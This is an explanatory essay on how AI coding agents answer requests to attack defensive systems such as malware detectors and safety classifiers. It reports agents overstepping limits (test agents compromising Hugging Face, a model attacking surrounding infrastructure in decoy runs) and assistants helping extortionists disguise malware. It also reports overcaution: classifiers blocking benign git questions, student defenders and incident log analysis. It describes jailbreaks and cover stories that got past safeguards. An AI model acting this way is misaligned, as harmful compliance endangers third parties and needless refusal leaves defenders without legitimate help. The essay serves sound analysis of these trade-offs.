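# How AI coding agents should respond when asked to build attacks on defensive systems

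## What these requests are and what decides the answer

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code and uses tools over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. People also use these agents for security work, some of which involves attacking defensive systems, which are software that detects or blocks harmful activity, such as malware detectors, spam filters, fraud detectors and AI safety classifiers. Defenders attack these systems to find gaps before someone else does, but criminals and spies who want to get past them can describe the job in the same words.

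Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that a named endpoint security product will not detect. Such products watch individual computers for malicious activity and block it. A penetration tester might ask because a client runs that product and wants to know how far an intruder would get. An engineer at the vendor might ask because the detection team needs new samples to work against. An attacker might ask because the product keeps catching their malware.

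Another user wants a batch of inputs that their company's own content classifier misses. People who maintain spam filters or moderation systems need such inputs to retrain them. AI developers test their own models in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used automated attackers to look for wordings that got past the model's training. The user's claim that the classifier belongs to their company is open to doubt, because a spammer can say the same about a filter they want to evade.

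Another request comes from an administrator who has just bought a security product and wants to check that it catches known threats. This testing is routine enough that companies sell it. Cymulate, a security vendor, counts detection testing and security control validation among its legitimate research. The request is mostly safe, because the threats are already in circulation and a missed detection leads to a complaint or a changed setting. But if the user starts altering the samples after each detection and running them again, the check has become a search for an undetectable program, even though each message may look little worse than the one before.

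An evasion tool is a program built to get past a defensive system unnoticed. The non-profit MITRE runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which used to list evasion under a single heading, Defense Evasion. In April 2026, MITRE split that heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). Hiding from a detector is different from switching it off, and a client who has agreed to one may strongly object to the other.

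Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Authorization is the main difference between this group and a real adversary.

A security capability is dual use if it serves both defence and attack. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that all security capabilities are dual use, so it sorts requests by how much more they help one side than the other. For Claude Fable 5, it prohibits bypassing antivirus and endpoint products, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use defence evasion. It classes red-teaming in general as high-risk dual use and setting up an endpoint product as benign. The request for an undetectable program is therefore prohibited whoever sends it, while the check on a new product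 comes close to being permitted. The request about the content classifier doesn't fit these categories well. Anthropic leaves anti-bot evasion, and fraud that involves no malware, outside the scope of these safeguards.

### Why the target matters

An ordinary hacking request has a specific target. Breaking into a company's server harms that company and perhaps its customers. An endpoint security product, however, runs on the machines of every customer who bought it, with much the same detection logic on each. A program that evades it in one office has a good chance of evading it in the next. Differences in settings reduce that chance, and vendor updates reduce it over time, but a successful evasion can still lead to harm for people who have nothing to do with the original test.

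The clearest public case is a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then staged it for live operations. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In the past, such a group had to work on new tools after each new detection rule, which was much of detection's value. Anthropic argues that AI now shifts that work back onto defenders, though it says only that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

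The case for letting agents do this work is that finding a gap in a defensive system can also strengthen everyone, if the vendor hears of it first. The case for finding software vulnerabilities is similar, and Anthropic allows much of that work because it judges that defenders gain more from disclosure than attackers do. It reaches the opposite conclusion about evasion, citing the potential for harm and how often evasion turns up in real attacks. Another reason may be that a patch closes a vulnerability in every copy that receives it, whereas a new detection rule may catch only the version of the attack that prompted it, and the attacker can build another.

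Attackers often want this help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 84% had used AI for defence evasion, the largest category, and about 55% had used it to bypass, disable or tamper with endpoint security tools. Because the sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, it can't show what share of people who seek help with evasion are attackers. Evasion was also about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts, so a request for it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a particular attacker is.

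### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot for an evasion tool gets text, and still has to make it run, test it against the defensive product, work out why it failed and come back with a better question. Each step takes skill, and many people would give up. A coding agent can do those steps itself if it has a copy of the product. It can run a program, read the product's verdict, change the program and try again for as long as the user pays. The espionage group had built this kind of loop.

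Agents can now keep this up for longer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days. This also helps defenders. Helton writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that agents help red teams reach their objectives much faster. A vendor could likewise run an agent against its own detector overnight and have a list of missed attacks by morning.

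An agent also acts on real systems. Guru and colleagues describe an espionage campaign from November 2025 in which Claude Code executed commands inside victims' networks and chose what to probe next, where a chatbot would only have suggested commands. Four in five of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code. However, accounts that used only the chat interface had much the same risk profile as those that used only the coding agent.

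Harm can occur without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models, in which agents taking a test of exploit-writing ability compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI later cautioned in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even when the user is honest and the test is legitimate, an agent asked to attack a defensive system may go outside the systems the test was supposed to cover, a risk that a chatbot hardly faces.

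### Three layers

The model's own judgement of a request is one of several layers that decide the answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its statement quoted in Fortune (2026) listed safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 is nearly the same, with model training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Three of these layers affect the answer while the user waits: the model's trained judgement, classifiers that screen the traffic, and permissions attached to the account. Offline monitoring mostly happens afterwards and takes effect through action on the account.

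The model's trained judgement is the oldest of the mechanisms that decide the answer. For the first Codex agent in 2025, OpenAI wrote a detailed policy on malware development and generated artificial prompts, code snippets and working environments to teach the model which tasks to refuse. The model has access to the task itself, so it can ask what the program is for or do only part of the job. But users can persuade it to help when it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyber requests (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests, since its fixed set of adversarial prompts was meant to defeat earlier models, according to the system card. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its production classifiers, and describes the results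 as a measure of only one layer of protection.

A safety classifier is a model that screens another AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited ones. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems, several of which can run at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm. When a classifier suspects an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the model's reply by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour. An unusually guarded answer may therefore be the result of a classifier.

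Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and check everything the model takes in, including files and search results. This matters for security work because an administrator testing a new product may type a mild question in a folder full of malware reports, and the reports could trigger a block. Anthropic also sets the threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks some legitimate work.

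Account permissions determine which rules apply to whom, and they can loosen or tighten the safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, vetted organisations can develop offensive tools if their red teams have applied to do so. After a series of requests that look risky, OpenAI may add checks to every request from an account, even those unrelated to security, and activity in Codex can affect the same person's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model if traffic crosses certain thresholds. The suspension may cover the entire organisation if the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier.

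These layers are not fully separate. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra itself refuse a wider range of dual-use requests. Two people could therefore send Astra the same request and get different answers solely because of their accounts' past activity.

### A refusal and a block

In April 2026 Helton asked Claude Code to help identify interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments. The reply began with "API Error" and said, in the third person, that Claude Code was unable to respond and that the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". It linked to a form for the verification programme and suggested switching to an older model if the problem continued.

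Very little of this looks like a model declining a task. A model refuses in the conversation, usually with a reason the user can answer, but Helton got a fixed notice with a form attached. The timing also suggests that the model didn't make the decision. AppSec Santa (2026), whose writer met a similar block when asking about a worm that targeted Claude Code, dates the new layer of classifiers, which scan each request before the model can respond, to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the same arrangement, with automatic blocks on prohibited uses and on high-risk dual use. Helton's question about git hooks appears to fit neither category.

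The terms companies use can obscure what decided the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, uses "refusal" for a classifier's decision. When the classifier declines a request to one of the newer Claude models, the calling program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, where it applies, the category "cyber". Anthropic notes that benign security work can trigger that category. The developer can usually send the identical request to another Claude model and get an answer. OpenAI's notices are vaguer. They may tell a Codex user that a request needs additional safety checks or that the content cannot be shown. OpenAI says that such a notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation.

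A user's options depend on whether a model refused the request or a classifier blocked it. Explaining the purpose of a test, or providing the client's written permission, can change the response of a model that is weighing the request. A classifier may process the same explanation, but it won't prompt the user for one, and further mention of malware could make a block more likely. After a block, switching to another model or changing the account's status usually helps, though even the status is no guarantee. Anthropic distinguishes between the two when it warns approved users that they may still encounter both "model refusals and classifier blocks".

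Helton applied to the programme and was approved within days, with the caveat that writing ransomware would still be prohibited. According to Helton, who published a screenshot, Claude Code then wrote ransomware when asked. One session is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, within about a week, Helton had a harmless question about git blocked, while neither the classifiers nor the model stopped a request that Anthropic prohibits for everyone.

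## Helping attackers and refusing defenders

An agent can make two mistakes with security requests. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a legitimate request, as happened with Helton's question about git. Harmful compliance means helping with a request that serves an attack. The ransomware Helton received came close to this. Helton did no damage with it, but a criminal who typed the same words would presumably have received it too.

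Making an agent more cautious reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal, unless the agent also gets better at telling attackers from defenders. A blocked defender can complain or publish a screenshot, but an attacker who got help has good reason to keep quiet, so developers learn about harmful compliance mostly from their own investigations.

### The case for helping

Nobody knows how well a defence works until someone has attacked it. Testing a detector only against known malware does not show whether it would catch a new attack. A coding agent can build a new attack for this test faster than most people could. If agents refuse, fewer defenders will run the test, and criminals will find some gaps before defenders do.

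A critic can accept all of this and still deny that a general-purpose agent should build new attacks for anyone who asks. Security vendors employ people to attack their own products, and AI developers could make arrangements with those vendors directly. Many customers only need to replay existing threats. This objection seems strong for an administrator checking a new purchase, but it is weaker for a red team whose client faces skilled intruders, because replaying old threats reveals little about how the client would cope with new ones.

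The case for helping also assumes that most people who ask are legitimate. That is plausible for security work as a whole, since students, administrators and professional testers surely outnumber criminals, but no AI developer appears to have published a figure. It is less clear for evasion tools, which few legitimate jobs require. The policy also affects who asks, because an agent known to write evasion tools without question would attract people whom other agents had turned away. Even with an honest majority, helping could do more harm than good if one attacker can cause more damage than a hundred testers can prevent.

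Supporters of helping add that attackers have other tools. In *The safety penalty*, written for Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) argues that attackers don't need to jailbreak a restricted model when they can pick one that doesn't refuse them. Bianco's examples are GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

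Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) offers some support for this. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A refusal from Fable 5 would have hindered an attacker very little in that case.

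The best evidence on the other side is how hard some attackers work to get access to the leading models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. Other criminals steal and resell access keys for AI services. Stolen keys also appeal to thieves for reasons other than the model's quality, because the victim pays for the thief's work and it runs under the victim's name. But the pursuit of an unreleased model is hard to explain unless the actor expected it to beat the free alternatives. Bianco also writes that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after AI companies banned them. Some may have, but Anthropic still found suspected state-sponsored groups using Claude in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and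 August 2026.

Attackers who are refused can often download a good substitute, but so can defenders. The availability of other tools therefore doesn't show by itself that refusals hurt defenders more. Bianco argues that substitutes serve attackers better because most security teams lack the hardware and expertise to run such a model at short notice. An attacker can choose a model before starting, whereas a defender may discover the refusal in the middle of an incident. This is a good reason to help people who are investigating an intrusion, but a much weaker reason to help a red team planning next month's test, which has time to set up another model.

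### The case for declining

An agent usually can't check who is asking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. In an instruction file for the agent, the criminal presented the work as network security testing under official support contracts. Claude Code then disguised hacking tools so that a malware detector would miss them, and suggested other approaches when the first attempts failed.

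However, a developer can check identities outside the conversation, as Anthropic does through its verification programme. The argument therefore applies only to unverified accounts. It supports declining by default, but leaves open how an agent should respond to people who have shown who they are.

Another reason to decline is that an evasion tool made for a test works unchanged in an attack, whereas an attacker who has only a written description of a weakness must still build the tool. A finished tool can also spread quickly. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The submissions came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might already be in use.

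However, an evasion tool becomes much less useful if the tester sends it to the vendor and the vendor updates its product. The update also hinders any criminal who had independently found the same gap, so the test may leave attackers worse off. But an agent can't make its user report anything, and vendors' updates are less effective against an attacker who can have an agent rebuild the malware after each detection, as the Russian espionage group did.

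Help may also matter most to the least skilled, because it lets them build tools they couldn't have written themselves, while it only saves experts time. Anthropic now says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The methods it documented in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign, have since spread to lone individuals.

Skilled attackers have also gained a great deal. Anthropic's attribution of the malware-rebuilding operation fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group that was already skilled at hacking. Anthropic also studied 832 banned accounts and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The gains to skilled attackers make the premise less accurate but hardly weaken the case for declining, since there is more harm for a refusal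 to prevent.

A more awkward reply is that the least skilled defenders also benefit most from help. A large bank can pay for a red team, but a small hospital probably can't, and an agent willing to attack the hospital's defences might be the only tester it gets. A policy designed to keep new abilities from novices will also keep them from the hospital's administrator.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

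Anthropic's 2025 report also contains the clearest example of a novice gaining an ability. A seller based in Britain, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to Anthropic, the seller was selling capable malware but seemed unable to write the encryption, build the evasion features or fix faults without Claude's help.

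The seller charged more for evasion than for the ransomware itself. A tool for making other programs undetectable cost $1,200, compared with $400 for the ransomware and $800 for a full kit with a management console. The seller advertised the products to criminals but described them as being for educational and research use only, which gave buyers much the same cover story that an agent might hear.

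Anthropic banned the account and added ways to detect when users upload, modify or generate malware. It named no victims. It inferred from the seller's activity that the seller depended on Claude, but could not find out what the same person would have managed with another model. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals only inconvenience people who would have succeeded anyway. In early 2025, a seller with these limitations would have had fewer good substitutes for Claude than a similar seller has now.

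ITPro reported that 560 of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned, or 67%, had been used to write malware with AI. The users' skill varied. The Russian-speaking developer whose work reached VirusTotal knew the internals of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to implement the malware.

### How often models refused student defenders

Researchers can measure over-refusal by collecting requests from people they know to be defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests AI models. Their paper, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, uses 2,390 single exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the whole event, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet,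 GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With attack-related words | 30.5% |
| Without attack-related words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same tasks, reworded to remove the claim | 13.7% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
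| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The eleven attack-related terms included "exploit", "payload" and "evasion". The most refused kind of task was system hardening, a clearly defensive job that involves closing off weak settings on a machine.

Most surprisingly, models refused students more often when they claimed authorisation by mentioning the contest or saying they were on the defending team. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A shorter account, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student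 described damage already under way, but this advantage disappeared when the request also included attack-related words or a claim of authorisation.

The study's overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably too high. The researchers found refusals by searching replies for set phrases, such as apologies and references to policy. When three of them read a sample of 200 replies, the automated method agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, while they counted 35%. The sample can't have been typical, because the same method flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the check doesn't show how much lower the true overall rate is.

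The researchers also used pattern matching to sort requests, assigning each to the first category whose keywords it matched. Most of the comparisons are between different requests, so attack-related words may simply be more common in riskier tasks. One published example asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team. The request was legitimate in its setting, but a careful model might reasonably have asked a question first.

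Some of the groups of requests are also small. The published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained an attack-related word, and that the study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests that combined such a word with a claim of authorisation, is based on about ten requests.

The rewording test comes closest to showing that claiming authorisation causes refusals. A language model removed the claim from requests while keeping the technical task, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the description suggests that the reworded requests were ones that models had already refused. Models often answer the same request differently on a second try, so some of these might have succeeded without rewording, and the study reports no control for this. The rewriting could also have altered more than the claim. It is reasonable to conclude that claiming authorisation did not help with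 these models, but the evidence that it made refusals more likely is weaker.

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether keywords explained the refusals. They trained simple predictors of refusal and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models were therefore probably responding to how closely a whole request resembled harmful ones, which deleting a few words from a blocklist would not have fixed.

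The researchers worry most about defensive agents, which can't always rephrase a refused request and may have standing instructions that include a statement that they are authorised. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers' data contain no agents. It became more persuasive a few months later, when people using agents to investigate a real attack ran into a similar problem.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

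Log analysis was the only task in the table that the 2024 models never refused. In July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed help with this task after an intruder had run thousands of automated actions inside the company's systems. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

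The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and used it to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused, but its later technical report did. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

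These investigators were analysing an attack that had already happened and had not asked for an evasion tool or any other new attack. The two kinds of request can involve the same malicious code, which is probably why the safeguards blocked this one, but an explanation of what the code did helps an attacker far less than a working tool would. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses of Fable 5 and treats blocks on them as likely false positives, so by Anthropic's own rules Fable should have helped. The incident is strong evidence of over-refusal but very little evidence about whether an agent should build something to defeat a detector.

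It is also weak evidence about the tools criminals have. Hugging Face wrote at the time that the attacker, whoever it was, was "bound by no usage policy". But the attacker was the set of OpenAI agents taking the exploit-writing test, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off its production classifiers for the test (OpenAI, 2026). An ordinary criminal could not have rented those models with their safeguards reduced in this way. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

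Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but some of the public reaction went further. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, who saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag their accounts during an incident. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his complaint matches what happened. Sacks's rule would cover far more than log analysis. Applied consistently, it would have American agents write any evasion tool that a Chinese model is willing to write.

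### The safety penalty and the safety margin

Bianco uses the incident to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty", the friction created when safeguards built for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Each time a model refuses, an analyst has to do the job by hand. Bianco thinks this used to be worth accepting because the leading commercial models were so much better than the alternatives. Now their safeguards are getting tighter and open-weight models have closed most of the gap, so defenders put up with more friction for a smaller advantage. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and either to keep a fallback model ready or to use one that won't refuse.

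Keeping a fallback is sensible whatever one thinks of the safeguards, and Hugging Face also recommends it. Bianco says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. Bianco says less about the people the safeguards stop, beyond arguing that they can go elsewhere.

Independent developers have run into milder versions of the same problem. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Fable 5 would not proofread that article, and that the service passed the job to a less capable model. Willison suspects that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect.

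Anthropic expected the wide safety margin around Fable 5 to block harmless requests. It says it accepted this because the margin let it release the model's other abilities to everyone, and because the margin makes many jailbreaks less harmful. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier tends to unlock only material in the margin, which is probably harmless, rather than the dangerous material the margin protects.

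Anthropic also faced pressure from the US government, which responded to the Amazon report by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging, and accepted this even though, by its own account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do. No government has taken a model off the market for refusing too many defensive requests, so a developer in that position has a strong incentive to prefer over-refusal.

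Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which helps someone whose debugging question looked suspicious. It did not help Hugging Face, whose investigators had trouble with Opus too. For work such as penetration testing and exploit development, Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking Fable 5 users until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors.

It is difficult to judge whether the wide margin has prevented attacks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the operations it disrupted up to August 2026, as one would expect if the safeguards worked. But Fable 5 had been widely available for only about two months by then, and attackers could get a lot done with Opus and Sonnet.

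### Why most blocks can hit legitimate users

If attackers are rare enough, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others. It would block 90 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any filter.

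The filter blocks 90 malicious requests and misses 10. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, or 5%, so about 85% of its 585 blocks are mistakes. Defenders who say that most blocks are mistakes could be right about this filter, even though it lets 95% of legitimate requests through.

The result depends heavily on the share of requests that are malicious. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were malicious, the same filter would stop 900 of them and block 450 legitimate ones, so only a third of its blocks would be mistakes. Requests for evasion tools may well come from attackers more often than general security questions do, which would justify treating them more strictly. Without a published figure for the share of attackers, nobody outside the companies can say how much more strictly.

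The same arithmetic applies to a wider safety margin. If a stricter setting stops 98% of the 100 malicious requests but blocks 15% of legitimate ones, it stops eight more malicious requests than before and blocks 1,485 legitimate ones, an increase of 990. It therefore blocks about 124 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. This could be worthwhile to stop one piece of working malware if most of the 124 are debugging questions that another model answers a few seconds later. It is much harder to defend if some come from investigators with an intruder still in their systems.

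## Judging a request by its technical content

A filter that could tell attackers from defenders more accurately would make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The easiest evidence for it to use is the user's stated purpose, but users can easily lie about that. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that depended on such a lie. According to the report, the operators, a Chinese state-sponsored group, said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. The deception lasted long enough for them to target about thirty organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

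An attacker can also leave out the purpose. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, each in two versions. One version revealed a malicious aim and the other asked a neutral technical question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 64% of the malicious versions and 93% of the neutral ones. GPT-4 answered 68% and 99%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81% and 90%. These models are old. The neutral versions also contained more technical detail, so leaving out the malicious aim may not explain the whole difference.

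Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, conclude in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the decision whether to refuse a request should depend on what the answer would do. In their main example, a user asks an agent to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the logs. Three leading models refused one version of this request and complied with another that differed only in its introductory text. Leading models also refused a request to collect user content from websites that block bots, which would arguably do less harm than stealing a company's passwords.

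One pair of prompts can't show how often this happens. The refused version apparently opened with an explicitly malicious purpose, and refusing it was reasonable. People rarely pretend to be criminals, so an admission of malice is better evidence of intent than an innocent explanation. The mistake was complying with the other version, which the experts working with Linder and colleagues rated as a real contribution to an attack and of limited benefit to defenders. An agent that judged only the content would have refused it. Such an agent would also ignore the occasional admission of malice, though few capable attackers make one.

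### The five ratings

Linder and colleagues want a policy that preserves as much value for defenders as possible while giving attackers as little as possible. They judge the risk from attackers by the harm a single answer could do, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage. They add up the value to defenders across all users, because it usually comes from many small improvements. They then rate each request on five dimensions.

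| Dimension | What it measures | Scale, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying fully | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user intends to attack | Negligible or none, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (10 or more) |
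| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often legitimate users would make this request or a very similar one | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

The paper illustrates the first dimension with a series of requests about the same codebase. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Searching it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing exploits for them contributes meaningfully. If the agent also finds vulnerable targets and runs the exploits against them, it has nearly automated the attack. When an answer could serve several attacks, the rating should reflect the one it would help most.

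Offensive Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. It rises if the harm could spread widely, would be hard to reverse or would probably go unnoticed. A medium rating fits a substantial data breach that takes months to recover from, while a high rating fits harm that could spread through a supply chain or an industry. Offensive Risk is rated as if the user were malicious, so it doesn't measure how likely that is.

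Technical Complexity is harder to use, because an expert-level answer helps both unskilled attackers and unskilled defenders, and a developer has to decide which effect matters more. Linder and colleagues list outcomes for their sample policies, including outcomes for three combinations of ratings that differ only in complexity. Each policy has the same outcome for all three.

An attack can have Defensive Benefit because a defender may use it to test a system. Expected Frequency indicates how many legitimate users a refusal would inconvenience. A low rating is also a sign of malice, but only a weak one, because some ordinary work, such as renewing a certificate, is rare.

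Specialists in cybersecurity and AI safeguards developed the five dimensions through repeated argument. They wrote requests that ranged from benign to clearly malicious and rated them on trial dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose. Then they looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. They added or redefined dimensions to separate these pairs, and stopped when they could find no more obvious pairs. This is a sensible way to find out what experts care about, but it doesn't show whether refusals based on the ratings would prevent any attacks. Linder and colleagues describe the framework as a synthesis of expert judgement rather than an objective measurement.

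### Two requests that look alike

To show what the ratings add, Linder and colleagues took two requests from Lukošiūtė and Swanda's collection. Both ask how to make software start automatically, one when a user logs in to a Windows computer and the other when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Both fall under the same technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They also fall under the same stage in each of two older models of the stages of an attack, one from the defence company Lockheed Martin and the other from the security company Mandiant.

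The experts rated both requests as a meaningful contribution with negligible defensive benefit. They rated the Windows request as low risk, apprentice-level in complexity and "quite common", and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and "quite uncommon". Plenty of legitimate programs start when someone logs in to Windows, and antivirus software would probably notice a malicious one. Network devices have weaker detection, and fewer people have a good reason to request code like this for them.

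The comparison is a fair criticism of any policy that bans attack techniques by name. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 partly does this, since it prohibits evasion, malware development and data exfiltration, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But Anthropic also considers frequency and benefit. For its Opus and Sonnet models, it defines prohibited uses as those that are almost always malicious and have little or no legitimate defensive application. The main difference is that Anthropic makes this judgement once for a whole category, while Linder and colleagues would make it for each request.

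The Windows example also shows a gap in the framework. Starting a program at login is useful for reasons unrelated to security, so a policy that requires some defensive benefit would refuse it. The paper describes the Windows request as having "meaningful defensive relevance" in the text but rates its defensive benefit as negligible in the table. A developer who wants to allow ordinary administration would have to give frequency a lot of weight.

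### Rating three requests

The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They cover three requests of the kinds this subject raises most often:

- **(a)** The user wants to check their own malware scanner with a standard harmless test file, which scanners are meant to flag, and with archived samples of known malware.
- **(b)** The user wants a test harness for their company's own content classifier, which would write new messages, run them through the classifier and record the ones it misses.
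- **(c)** The user wants a new program that a named commercial security product will not detect.

| | (a) Known samples | (b) Classifier harness | (c) Undetected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | None or almost none | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive Risk | Low | Medium | High |
| Technical Complexity | Apprentice | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive Benefit | Moderate | Significant | Moderate |
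| Expected Frequency | Quite common | Quite common | Quite uncommon |
| Strict rule | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
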